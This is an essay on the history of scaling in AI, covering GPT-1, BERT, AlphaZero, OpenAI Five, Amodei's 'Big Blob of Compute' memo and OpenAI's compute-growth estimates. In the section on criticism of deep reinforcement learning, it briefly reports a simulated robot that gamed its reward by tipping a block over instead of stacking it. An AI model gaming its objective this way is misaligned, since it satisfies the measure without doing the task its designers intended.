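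OpenAI trained the model on a collection of books with 800 million words, then on labelled examples for each task. According to *GPT-1*, a later summary, it had the best results on 9 of 12 tasks. On one of them, choosing the right ending for a short story, accuracy rose from 77.6% to 86.5%. In OpenAI's tests, replacing the transformer with an LSTM lowered the average score across tasks by 5.6 points, and skipping the training on unlabelled text lowered it by 14.8.

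In its announcement, *Improving language understanding with unsupervised learning* (2018), OpenAI called the system "scalable" and hoped for research on "larger and more diverse datasets". It argued that unsupervised learning "scales well with current trends" in computing power and raw data, because people no longer have to label every example. OpenAI also thought the model's gains on tests of world knowledge came mostly from unlabelled text. The result impressed Dario Amodei, who had since joined the company. In the announcement, OpenAI expressed hope for larger systems but did not predict how well they would do.

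In October 2018, Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google argued in *BERT* that reading only from left to right limits a model. In "the doctor wrote a ___ for antibiotics", the words after the gap help as much as those before it. BERT therefore hides 15% of the word pieces in a passage and predicts them from the text on both sides. It also learns to tell whether one passage followed another in the original text. Because it learns to predict only the hidden pieces on each pass, it improves somewhat more slowly at first than a left-to-right model.

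The team trained a smaller BERT with 110 million parameters, chosen to match GPT-1, and a larger one with 340 million. On a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a sentence, a system with ELMo scored 59.2%, GPT-1 78.0%, a human expert 85.0% and the larger BERT 86.3%. These scores don't isolate the effect of size, because BERT also had four times as much text as GPT-1 (the team added Wikipedia to the books) and processed four times as many words in each training step.

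The controlled experiments are more informative. The first column of results below compares two models the size of the smaller BERT, trained on the same text. One predicts hidden words from the words on both sides, and the other predicts the next word. The second column compares the two sizes of BERT.

| Test | Gain from reading both ways | Gain from 3 times the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 1.8 points | 2.2 points |
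| Whether two sentences mean the same | 9.0 points | 1.1 points |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |
| Finding answers in a passage (SQuAD) | 10.1 points | 2.4 points |

Devlin and colleagues called reading in both directions the "single most important new contribution". The claim holds for two of the four tests, but size helped slightly more on the other two. The SQuAD figure also exaggerates the benefit of reading in both directions, because a left-to-right model has to mark an answer without seeing the text after it. When the team added a small two-way LSTM to the left-to-right model to fix this, the gap shrank from 10.1 points to 3.0.

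The BERT paper's most important finding about scale concerned small datasets. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same, which has only 3,600 labelled examples, accuracy rose from 79.8% with 3 layers to 86.7% with 12 and 87.8% with the larger 24-layer model. A large network would normally overfit on so few examples. The team wrote that it had "long been known" that size helps with translation and language modelling, but they believed they were the first to show convincingly that "extreme model sizes" also help on very small tasks, provided the model has had enough pre-training. An earlier study by Peters and others had found no consistent benefit from doubling the number of layers, and an older one had found none from going beyond 600 units.

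BERT's results, available before GPT-2, were good evidence that scale improves performance. Devlin and colleagues did not fit a curve to the results or forecast how a larger model would perform, so they did not claim that the improvement was predictable. The test scores also left open whether BERT understood language or relied on surface patterns in the labelled examples. The team described studying what BERT had learned about language as important future work.

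### What later evidence added

The stronger evidence for scaling next-word prediction came after 2018. *The Diminishing Returns of Masked Language Models to Science* (2022) cites two studies from 2020: the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues, and the GPT-3 paper by Brown and colleagues, which showed that larger models learn new tasks better from a few examples. It notes that both covered only GPT-type models.

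At small sizes, the case for GPT's design was much weaker. *Benchmarking down-scaled (not so large) pre-trained language models* (2021) compared small versions of several designs after fine-tuning. Models trained to predict the next word generally did worst, and adding layers did not help them, perhaps because they needed more text. BERT-type models improved fairly smoothly with size. A researcher with a modest budget in 2018 therefore had good reason to prefer BERT.

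GPT-2 changed what people could expect from next-word prediction alone. OpenAI had tried GPT-1 on some tasks without labelled examples, but its main results relied on them. All the results OpenAI announced for GPT-2 came without task-specific training. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), the GPT-2 paper, also plotted scores on translation, summarization and question answering against model size.

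## Reinforcement learning with very large amounts of compute, 2016 to 2018

Unlike a language model, which learns from text that people have already written, a reinforcement learning program makes its own training data by acting and recording what happens. A laboratory with more computers can therefore also have more data. In 2017 and 2018, DeepMind and OpenAI trained game-playing programs on far more experience than a person could gain in a lifetime. OpenAI concluded that researchers, including its own, had underrated existing algorithms. But games suit reinforcement learning unusually well, as critics had pointed out before OpenAI announced its best-known result.

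### Rewards, self-play and long games

A reinforcement learning program, or agent, repeatedly observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. In chess, the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the agent's policy, which gives a probability to each possible action. Training uses rewards rather than examples of correct actions, and makes an action more probable if it led to more reward than expected.

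In self-play, the agent plays against copies of itself. A beginner therefore meets other beginners, and the opposition improves as the agent does.

Long games make learning harder. If an agent wins after 20,000 actions, the result gives very little information about which of them helped. The usual remedy is discounting, which counts a reward for less the further away it is:

value = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

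Here r₁ is the reward one step from now, and the discount factor γ is slightly less than 1. A low γ removes the noise of distant events, but it also removes any reason to give something up now for a larger reward later. Many researchers therefore expected long games to need hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one part of the agent sets goals, such as capturing a tower, and another part works out the individual movements. The part that sets goals then has dozens of decisions to learn from instead of thousands.

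### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. It had learned first from expert human games and then from self-play. In October 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. They removed the human games and the hand-designed input features, leaving only the stones on the board and the rules. They also merged two networks into one and dropped the fast simulated games that AlphaGo had played to the end to evaluate positions.

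They added a new training algorithm built around search. Before each move, the program explores 1,600 possible continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly and has explored little. Training then repeats a loop:

1. The program plays itself, using search to choose every move.
2. It stores each position, the search's probability π for each move, and the winner z (1 or −1).
3. Gradient descent moves the network's own move probabilities p towards π, and its forecast of the result v towards z.
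4. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which become stronger in turn.

The loss for one position is

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. Search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so the network always has something better to imitate.

AlphaGo Zero started from random play and overtook the version that had beaten Lee after 36 hours. After three days and 4.9 million games of training, it beat that version 100–0, running on 4 of Google's specialised chips while the older version used 48. DeepMind also trained a second network with the same design to predict expert human moves. That network was better at first, but the self-taught player defeated it within its first day of training.

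A larger AlphaGo Zero network then trained for 40 days on 29 million games. It won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had the same algorithm and architecture but also used human data and features. OpenAI later estimated that AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much training compute as AlexNet, which works out to very roughly 1,700 petaflop/s-days.

Scale was only part of the explanation. When DeepMind trained different networks on the same set of games, a newer type of layer added over 600 points of Elo, a rating on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Merging the two networks added around 600 more. Search during play mattered even more. The final program was rated 5,185 with it and 3,055 without it.

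Two months later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. They removed the parts that relied on the symmetry of the Go board and trained a separate network for each game with almost the same settings.

| Game | Opponent | Training time to overtake a champion program | Wins, draws and losses in 100 games |
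|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 4 hours | 28, 72, 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | under 2 hours | 90, 2, 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero (3-day version) | 8 hours (to overtake the version that beat Lee) | 60, 0, 40 |

AlphaZero's training times were short, but it played a very large number of games. It used 5,000 chips to generate games and only 64 to train the network. According to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025), AlphaZero needed about 20 million games of chess to reach superhuman strength and played about 44 million in all.

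DeepMind concluded that pure reinforcement learning was "fully feasible, even in the most challenging of domains". The evidence was excellent for board games, but AlphaZero relied on simulating the game both in training and in play. A program can simulate Go perfectly with very little compute, but it cannot do the same for most problems outside games.

### An old method on 1,440 processor cores

OpenAI had meanwhile tried a simpler way to use many computers. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), a team that included Sutskever, revived a method from the 1970s. An evolution strategy makes many copies of a network, adds random noise to the weights of each, and lets every copy play a whole game. It then shifts the original weights towards the copies that scored best:

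new weights = old weights + step size × average of (score × noise) / σ

where σ sets the size of the changes. Suppose a single weight is 1.0 and σ is 0.1. Raising the weight to 1.1 gives a score of 12, and lowering it to 0.9 gives 8. The noise is +1 in one case and −1 in the other, so the average is (12 − 8)/2 = 2, and dividing by σ gives 20. With a step size of 0.001, the weight rises to 1.02.

The method suits large clusters because the processors need to exchange very little data. Each one can recreate the others' noise from shared random seeds, so it has to send only its score. Policy gradient methods, a standard kind of reinforcement learning, require processors to send each other whole gradients. Teaching a simulated humanoid to walk took about 11 hours on one 18-core machine and 10 minutes on 1,440 cores, a speedup of about 66 times with 80 times as many cores.

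The evolution strategy improved speed more than ability. On 51 Atari video games, an hour of training with it gave better scores than a day of training with a standard method on 23 games and worse scores on 28. It needed three to ten times as much data to match the standard method on most games. It was also unreliable until the team changed how the network normalised its signals.

Salimans and colleagues thought evolution strategies had a special advantage in long games. In ordinary reinforcement learning, noise enters at every action, so the variance of the estimated gradient grows almost in proportion to the length of the game. An evolution strategy adds noise only once, to the weights. They wrote that ordinary "RL needs hierarchy to succeed" at learning long-term strategy. A year later, OpenAI reported evidence against that claim about hierarchy.

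### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units. OpenAI's agent acted on every fourth frame, or 7.5 times a second, for about 20,000 actions a game. An average position had around 1,000 valid actions, compared with 35 in chess.

*OpenAI Five* (OpenAI, June 2018) announced that OpenAI's agents had begun to beat amateur teams. The agents had learned entirely from self-play, without search or human games, using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI had published the year before. PPO estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected, then raises or lowers its probability, but limits how much one batch of data can change it. With a limit of 20%, raising an action's probability from 10% to more than 12% brings no further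 benefit in that update.

OpenAI scaled up its Dota bot's training experience and compute much more than the model itself. The bot trained on 256 GPUs and 128,000 CPU cores, which together played 180 years of Dota a day. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) put the figure at 900 years, counting each of the five players separately. The network was small. Its parameters took up 58 megabytes, which at four bytes each is about 15 million parameters, a quarter as many as AlexNet had.

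The discount factor shows how far ahead the agents had to look. The half-life of a reward is the delay after which it counts for half as much:

half-life in steps = ln 0.5 / ln γ

With a discount factor (γ) of 0.998, a reward counts for half its value when it is 346 steps away, or 46 seconds at 7.5 steps a second. During training, OpenAI raised γ to 0.9997, which lengthened this half-life to 2,310 steps, or about five minutes. A reward five minutes away then counted for 51% of its value instead of 1%. The longest half-life in the original PPO paper had been half a second.

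OpenAI wrote that researchers, "including ourselves", had generally believed that such long horizons would require fundamental advances such as hierarchical methods. Its results suggested that "we haven't been giving today's algorithms enough credit", at least with enough scale and a reasonable way of exploring. This is unusually good evidence of what researchers believed, because OpenAI recorded its earlier expectation and its change of mind at the time. Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, left out most of the qualifications when he told Quartz, "As long as the AI can explore, it will learn, given enough time."

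On 5 August, OpenAI Five won a best-of-three match against players ranked above 99.95% of the public, though it lost the third game after the audience deliberately chose bad characters for it (OpenAI, 2018). Later that month it lost both of its games at The International, the game's main tournament, to the professional team paiN Gaming in 51 minutes and to a group of Chinese stars in 45. OpenAI said in *The International 2018* (2018) that the system had kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes, and blamed the losses on too little training, software bugs and the remaining hand-written rules. With more training and development, the system beat the world champions, OG, 2–0 in April 2019.

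### How much of the result was due to scale

The fuller account by Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, supports the central claim about long horizons. When they trained an already trained agent further with longer horizons, it won more often, up to the longest horizon they tried (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains shrank as horizons approached that length. The team had considered evolution strategies early on, but PPO was the first method to make progress.

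Besides the reward for winning, the agents received points for gold, kills and other signs of progress, and penalties for dying. These frequent rewards helped a good deal, because they made it easier to tell which actions had worked. When OpenAI trained a one-on-one version with rewards only for winning and losing, it learned about ten times more slowly and reached only the level of semi-professionals.

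OpenAI also simplified the game. The agents received its state as about 20,000 numbers instead of having to interpret the screen. Hand-written rules chose which items to buy, which is part of long-term strategy. The June version left out some central features of professional play, and even the version that beat the champions in 2019 could handle only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. Until six days before the games at The International, every hero also had an invulnerable courier to bring it supplies, which let the agents attack almost without a break. OpenAI did not think the change to the couriers caused the defeats.

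Exploration also required varied training conditions, not just more time. An early one-on-one agent beat scripted opponents but struggled against people. It started to beat people after OpenAI randomly varied the health, speed and other properties of units during training, which forced it to try more strategies.

The most informative test came after the match with OG, when the designers trained a new agent from scratch with the final code and settings. The winning system had used about 770 petaflop/s-days over ten months, during which the designers repeatedly changed the code and the game itself changed. The new agent used 150 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth as much, and won more than 98% of its games against the winning system. Better engineering accounted for the reduction, although the team had learned much of that engineering from the first run.

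Adding more machines also gave diminishing returns in learning speed. In early training, processing eight times as much experience per update made learning about 2.5 times as fast. Using each piece of experience two or three times instead of once could halve the speed, and data only a few minutes out of date slowed training significantly. Berner and colleagues concluded that data quality mattered even more than compute in this early phase.

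They nevertheless made a task sufficiency claim, hypothesising that their methods could solve any continuous game between two opposing teams that can be simulated in hundreds of thousands of parallel copies. This is a large class of games, but it excludes most of what people do for a living, which can't be simulated at that scale.

### The criticism of early 2018

Four months before the announcement, Alex Irpan (2018), who worked on robotics at Google, had argued against the method in the essay *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*. Irpan expected the method to work eventually but thought its published successes hid how often it failed.

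The main complaint was that reinforcement learning needed too much data. One of the best Atari systems of the time needed 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, to match typical human scores in games that most people pick up within minutes. The previous record was 70 million frames, so better algorithms had already cut the requirement by almost three-quarters. A laboratory can ignore the problem in games, where experience is easy to generate, but a robot that has to move real objects can't get 180 years of practice in a day.

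Reward functions also caused problems. In one experiment, a simulated robot that was supposed to stack one block on another was rewarded for the height of the first block's bottom face, and it learned to tip the block over instead. Results also varied by chance. In Irpan's tests on balancing a pendulum, three of ten runs failed even though only the random seed differed, and the field's standards counted this as success.

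Irpan wrote that success was more likely with almost unlimited experience, a simplified problem, self-play, and a reward that is clear or at least frequent. OpenAI Five had nearly all of these, so its victory did little to answer Irpan's doubts about robots and other practical uses. Irpan could find only two practical uses at Google, saving power in data centres and designing neural networks automatically.

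The result did change Irpan's mind about hardware. In a post written that June, Irpan (2018) had expected the long time horizon to require something beyond plain PPO. Irpan had previously given hardware and software equal credit for AI progress, but now leaned towards 60–40 in favour of hardware, because too many standard algorithms "just work if you try them at the right scale". The shift was modest and did not amount to a claim that hardware is enough.

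Other critics objected to learning from scratch. The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw* compared it to learning a board game by losing thousands of times without ever asking what the aim is. Irpan had suggested avoiding this by training a network on examples first and using reinforcement learning only to refine it, a method already used for the first AlphaGo.

Two years after the essay, Chen Tessler of the Technion in Israel replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that researchers had dealt with most of the problems it described. But Tessler credited "huge algorithmic advances", including methods that learn from less data or from human preferences. If that is right, the reply supports optimism about deep reinforcement learning more than it supports the argument for scale.

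### Reinforcement learning for language models

Reinforcement learning later became central to language models in much the way Irpan had suggested. A pre-trained model already solves some mathematics and programming problems, so it soon earns rewards, and a computer can check many of its answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model, used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

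Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring what further compute buys. They found that the share of problems solved, R, followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here C is the compute, R₀ the starting score, A the ceiling, M the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B the steepness of the curve. If B is 1, ten times M gives 91% of the possible gain and a hundred times M gives 99%. This curve soon levels off, unlike a power law for a model's loss.

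The team fitted a curve to the first half of a training run and accurately predicted the score at 100,000 GPU-hours. Their training recipe combined existing methods, which fits OpenAI's lesson from Dota. But recipes had different ceilings on their scores, and some that looked better with little compute ended up worse with a lot. Doing the last layer's arithmetic more precisely raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%, a gain that more compute alone could not have produced.

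The predictions are less reliable outside the training task. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics, with or without some programming, using up to nearly twice the compute of the runs to which they had fitted their curves. The curves predicted results well in mathematics but much less well in programming and planning. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) also uses curves to predict the results of large experiments from small ones, but argues against scaling laws for arbitrary environments. An agent's data changes as its policy improves, which does not happen when a model learns from a fixed body of text.

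Researchers also disagree about whether this training teaches models anything new. Cheng and colleagues compared solutions to 240 questions before and after reinforcement learning. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, so training mostly made the model favour some of its existing strategies. About 13% of the answers after training used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question, though more attempts might have produced it. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human examples, had discovered corner sequences that were new to professional players.

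A model's gains from reinforcement learning also depend on its pre-training. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), models with a lower pre-training loss did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning. Within the range the study fitted, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute added the same number of points.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks scaling up reinforcement learning will soon become too expensive. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he estimated from OpenAI's published results that it typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times as much compute when the model answers. He thought companies had been able to afford large increases only because they started with so little. In a reply, Epoch AI agreed that extra compute when answering often seems better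 value for tasks a model can already do. But it thought the data was limited and that training had probably become much more efficient since. It also pointed out that reinforcement learning can enable a model to do tasks it could not do before, however long it had to answer.

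## Dario Amodei's memo on the "Big Blob of Compute"

Dario Amodei worked on speech recognition at Baidu, then joined OpenAI in 2016. There he wrote an internal memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he dates to 2017. As he describes it, the memo argued that a few basic ingredients matter a great deal in AI and that clever new methods matter little. No published copy is known, so almost everything known about the memo comes from interviews he gave between 2023 and 2026. Amodei later led the work on GPT-3 and co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

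### A document few people have read

In a 2023 interview with Patel, Amodei said he still had not made the memo public and probably should "for historical reasons". He had shown it to only a few people. He said he was partly inspired by Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction and kept the idea secret, though he added that people in Silicon Valley might simply have delusions of grandeur.

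Other accounts also describe him as secretive. According to The Information's *AWS Tells Engineers to Cut CPU Waste Amid Crunch*, he used computers kept off the internet to write early OpenAI memos. The article does not specify whether this memo was one of them. According to a Wall Street Journal account carried by To Vima (2026), Amodei argued in early 2016 that AI developers should tell the government about sensitive matters, such as the speed of progress, before telling the public. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that his long internal documents inspired some colleagues and struck others as heavy-handed.

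In *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation among Anthropic's founders, one founder remembers visiting Amodei's office shortly before they started working together. The founder says Amodei was "probably explaining the big blob of compute", along with parameter counts and the number of neurons in the brain. The transcript does not name the speaker or give a date, and the speaker is recalling a conversation, not the memo. The recollection suggests that Amodei was making the argument to people around him, but it can't confirm what he wrote.

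### The seven factors

Amodei gave his fullest list in February 2026, in an interview that Patel published as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He thought he had named seven things that matter. The first five are:

1. **Raw compute.** This is the computing power available for training, which limits how large a network a laboratory can train and on how many examples.
2. **Quantity of data.** A large network with too few examples overfits.
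3. **Quality and breadth of data.** The examples must cover a wide range of cases. Amodei recalled that GPT-1, trained on books, did not generalize well to other kinds of text, and that generalization began with GPT-2, which trained on a broad collection of web pages.
4. **Length of training.** A network that stops training early has not learned all it could from its data.
5. **An objective that can scale.** Whatever training rewards must leave room for improvement as the model gets better. Amodei's examples were predicting the next word and reaching a goal in reinforcement learning.

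The sixth and seventh were normalization and conditioning, which keep training numerically stable. Deep Speech 2 also used normalization. Without it, a signal that weakened by 20% at each of 50 layers would end up at about 1/70,000 of its original strength.

Conditioning describes how evenly the loss responds to different weights. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and its loss is 50a² + 0.5b². The slopes are 100a and b, so a step of size s multiplies a by (1 − 100s) and b by (1 − s). If the step size is above 0.02, a swings back and forth across zero by growing amounts. A step size of 0.01 brings a to zero at once, but b then needs 69 steps to shrink by half. Both weights reach zero in one step if each has its own step size, 0.01 for a and 1 for b. Amodei said this kind of problem is why Adam, a training method that adapts the step size for each weight, works better than plain gradient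 descent.

Despite the memo's title, only two of its seven factors, raw compute and length of training, concern the amount of computation. Two more concern data, and the last three are matters of design that a laboratory can get wrong however many chips it owns. Even the factors that a laboratory can buy more of have to grow together. In an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (November 2024), Amodei compared network size, data and training time to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, which stops when any one of them runs out.

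Amodei gave a somewhat different list in 2023. He named the number of parameters as a separate factor and did not mention length of training. He also included "symmetries", meaning that the network's design must suit the structure of the data, as a convolutional network suits images. He had forgotten the seventh factor, and said the exact number was unimportant because there could as easily have been five or nine.

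The symmetries matter most for judging the memo because they are the only factor on either list that directly covers a network's architecture. Amodei used them to explain the success of transformers. An LSTM can't look back over its whole input, so in his terms it blocks the compute from flowing, and the transformer removed the block. If the memo did include symmetries, it allowed for an invention as important as the transformer. If Amodei added them in hindsight, the original claim was stronger but less accurate, since language models needed a new architecture as well as more compute.

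### Speech, a remark by Sutskever, and GPT-1

Amodei trained as a physicist and biophysicist, and took his first job in AI at Baidu in November 2014. Baidu told him to build the best speech recogniser he could and gave him plenty of data and GPUs. He thinks this helped him, because an academic researcher has to come up with something new and clever, while he could try the simplest experiments. He added layers, trained for longer and used more data, and the results kept improving. He told Fridman that he "didn't measure things precisely in those days", although the Deep Speech 2 paper of December 2015 did include measurements. At the time he thought the pattern might hold only for speech.

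Amodei met Sutskever shortly before OpenAI started at the end of 2015. One of the first things Sutskever told him was that "the models, they just want to learn", meaning that training tends to work once researchers remove obstacles such as poor data, too small a network or bad numerics. Several items on Amodei's list are obstacles of this kind. Amodei said Sutskever's remark persuaded him that what he had seen in speech was general.

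At OpenAI, Amodei saw the same pattern in the video game Dota and in robotics. Many people considered robotics a counterexample because its progress was slow. Amodei thought robotics only lacked data, and that results improved in the same way on the data that existed.

GPT-1 then convinced him that language was the place to apply the idea. He already thought predicting text could teach a model almost anything, even how to keep track of what a character in a story believes. After seeing how easily Alec Radford could adapt GPT-1 to other tasks, he thought a good language model was "sort of halfway to everywhere", as he told Patel.

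Amodei had no theory to explain the pattern. In 2023 he still called it "almost entirely an empirical fact" and offered only a guess, which resembles Dean's argument that bigger networks have room for rarer patterns. A calculation shows how a long tail of such patterns could produce a smooth curve. Suppose the r-th most common pattern contributes 1/r^1.1 to the total a model could learn. After the model has learned the n most common patterns, about 10/n^0.1 remains. This is a power law, so learning ten times as many patterns always removes 21% of the remainder. But the calculation assumes a tail of the right shape, and it doesn't explain why a larger network should learn proportionately more patterns.

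### The puzzle of the date

In 2023 Amodei said he thought he had written the memo around when the transformer paper came out, in June 2017, but he couldn't remember which came first. Google researchers published that paper. In one answer in February 2026, he said that he had held the hypothesis since 2017 and that GPT-1, which OpenAI published in June 2018, "had just come out" when he wrote the memo.

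He may have meant that GPT-1 had come out inside OpenAI, before its public release. He told Fridman that he first saw its results in 2017. GPT-1 is a transformer, so this would put the memo in the second half of 2017, after the transformer paper.

Amodei may instead have written the memo in mid-2018 and got the year wrong. That date fits his remark about GPT-1, but it is a year after the transformer paper and only nine months before Rich Sutton's March 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which Amodei placed "a couple years later".

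Or Amodei may have written the memo around mid-2017 and connected it with GPT-1 only in hindsight. Radford had published another striking result that April, a network with a unit that tracked sentiment, and Amodei could have confused the two. He could also have written a draft in 2017 and revised it in 2018, though he has never mentioned a second version. He does seem to mix up his memories of the period. He included AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, among the projects of "those days", but it was not unveiled until January 2019.

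Only a dated copy could settle when Amodei wrote the memo, and the date affects how much credit it deserves. A memo from mid-2017 would have come before Baidu's paper on power laws in four kinds of task. By the summer of 2018, both that paper and OpenAI's analysis of training compute, which Amodei co-wrote, were public.

### Conviction and a coin toss

Amodei's accounts of his confidence also differ. He told Fridman that he "really got conviction" sometime between 2014 and 2017 that scaled-up models would handle a very wide range of cognitive tasks. In 2026 he told Patel that he wasn't sure when he first saw the scaling "back in 2019", and called it "a 50/50 thing". He said he had claimed at the time that success was much more likely than anyone else thought.

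The two statements may refer to different things. The 50% came up in a discussion of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", which is far more than a model that does well at many tasks. By 2026 he put the chance of reaching that within ten years at 90%. A researcher can also commit firmly to an idea with an even chance of being right, if few others are working on it. One of the founders says in the Anthropic conversation that being right half the time on such bets contributes a great deal.

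The 2019 figure is hard to read as certainty about general intelligence. Amodei also recalled that when he first heard experts argue against scaling, he thought he was probably wrong. Even in 2020, after GPT-3, he wondered whether adding reinforcement learning would be more efficient than continuing to enlarge the model. These doubts make his account more believable, since someone polishing the story would have had reason to leave them out. They also show that he was much less confident than Sutskever, who guaranteed success in a 2014 slide.

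### How it compares with "The Bitter Lesson"

Amodei says his hypothesis is basically the same as the one in Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson". Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, based his argument on seventy years of AI research. Researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision had repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use ever more computation eventually did much better. Both men advise against relying on clever hand-built techniques.

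Sutton and Amodei were answering different questions, however. Sutton's essay is about which kinds of methods win in the long run as computation gets cheaper. He singled out learning and search, and search is not on Amodei's list. Amodei was describing what a laboratory needs to train a network successfully, so he included practical conditions, such as numerical stability, that Sutton had no reason to discuss.

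One can also accept Sutton's lesson and still think that current methods are the wrong ones to scale. Sutton has become a prominent skeptic of large language models. Patel put a version of the objection to Amodei, though he warned that it might not be exactly Sutton's view. In this version, researchers may be scaling the wrong thing, because a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built practice environments to learn to use a spreadsheet.

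Amodei agreed that there was a puzzle, since models train on trillions of words and people never see that many, but he guessed that it probably doesn't matter. A person's brain starts with structure from evolution, while a model starts from random weights, so he thinks training does part of what evolution did for people as well as part of what learning does. This explains why a model might need more data than a child. It doesn't rule out a better learning method, and Sutton's followers would want to know whether one exists.

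### Whether anything could refute the list

A list like this is hard to prove wrong. If a larger model disappoints, a defender can say that the data was too narrow, the objective was poor or the numerics were unstable, and often the only evidence of the fault is the disappointing result. Amodei has reasoned this way, offering explanations that leave the list intact. He attributed slow progress in robotics to missing data. When Patel asked in 2023 how he would explain a plateau below human level, he suggested a shortage of data or compute, or the wrong architecture. If none of those was the cause, he would suspect next-word prediction, because the few words that matter most for a skill such as programming might have too little influence on the loss.

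Amodei's summary of past objections has a similar weakness. Critics said that models would master grammar but not meaning, or sentences but not paragraphs. Each time, he told Fridman, researchers either found a way around the problem or "scaling just is the way around". Only the second outcome is evidence for scale, since the first could equally well support the view that progress depends on new ideas.

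The best reply is that researchers can test each excuse separately. If unstable numerics caused a plateau, fixing them should make the same network improve again with the same data. If it doesn't improve, a defender can no longer blame the numerics. Amodei said that some models had seemed to level off until researchers found the fault.

Amodei's list included no special component for reasoning, though in 2017 some researchers were working on reasoning as a separate problem from language models. If such a component had been necessary, he would have been wrong. Instead, companies built reasoning models by training ordinary language models further with reinforcement learning, one of the two objectives he named. By 2026, he said, results on mathematics contests and many other tasks were rising steadily with the logarithm of the length of that training. He made an exception for values, telling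 Patel in 2023 that a model which learns to predict the world learns facts, but that good values are "not guaranteed to emerge with scale".

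## OpenAI's 2018 analysis of growth in training compute

Amodei put raw compute first on his list of what matters in AI, and in May 2018 he and his OpenAI colleague Danny Hernandez published estimates of its growth. In *AI and Compute*, a post on OpenAI's blog, they estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012, rising 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program. Unlike Amodei's memo, the post was public, and readers could redo much of the arithmetic. Hernandez said in a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*, that OpenAI wrote such posts for a broad audience that included "all decision-makers in the world".

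### Two ways to estimate training compute

Amodei and Hernandez named better algorithms, data and compute as the three things that drive progress in AI. They studied compute because it is by far the easiest to measure. They measured the compute used to train individual models because they thought this was more likely to track how powerful the best models were than chip speed or data centre size. They picked systems that were fairly well known, had used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail to estimate their training compute.

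Their first method counts the operations directly. For AlexNet, the sum is

1.2 million images × 90 passes × 0.75 billion multiply-adds × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations

The 2 is there because a multiplication and an addition count as two operations. The 3 covers the whole training step, since computing the gradient takes about twice as much work as running the network forwards. Dividing by 8.6 × 10¹⁹ gives OpenAI's figure of 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. (The rounded inputs shown here actually multiply to 4.9 × 10¹⁷, so OpenAI probably started from more exact ones.)

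The second method works from the hardware and is useful when a paper does not describe the network fully. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two GPUs, each with a top speed of 0.00158 petaflop/s. Chips rarely reach their top speed in practice, so Amodei and Hernandez assumed a third of it:

2 GPUs × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × ⅓ ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

The assumed third is the weakest part of this estimate. If the GPUs had really run at half their top speed, the answer would be 0.0087. But where OpenAI could use both methods, they agreed well:

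| System | Counting operations | GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Sutskever's translation model | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG, an image network | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| Deep Speech 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural architecture search | 22 | 31 |

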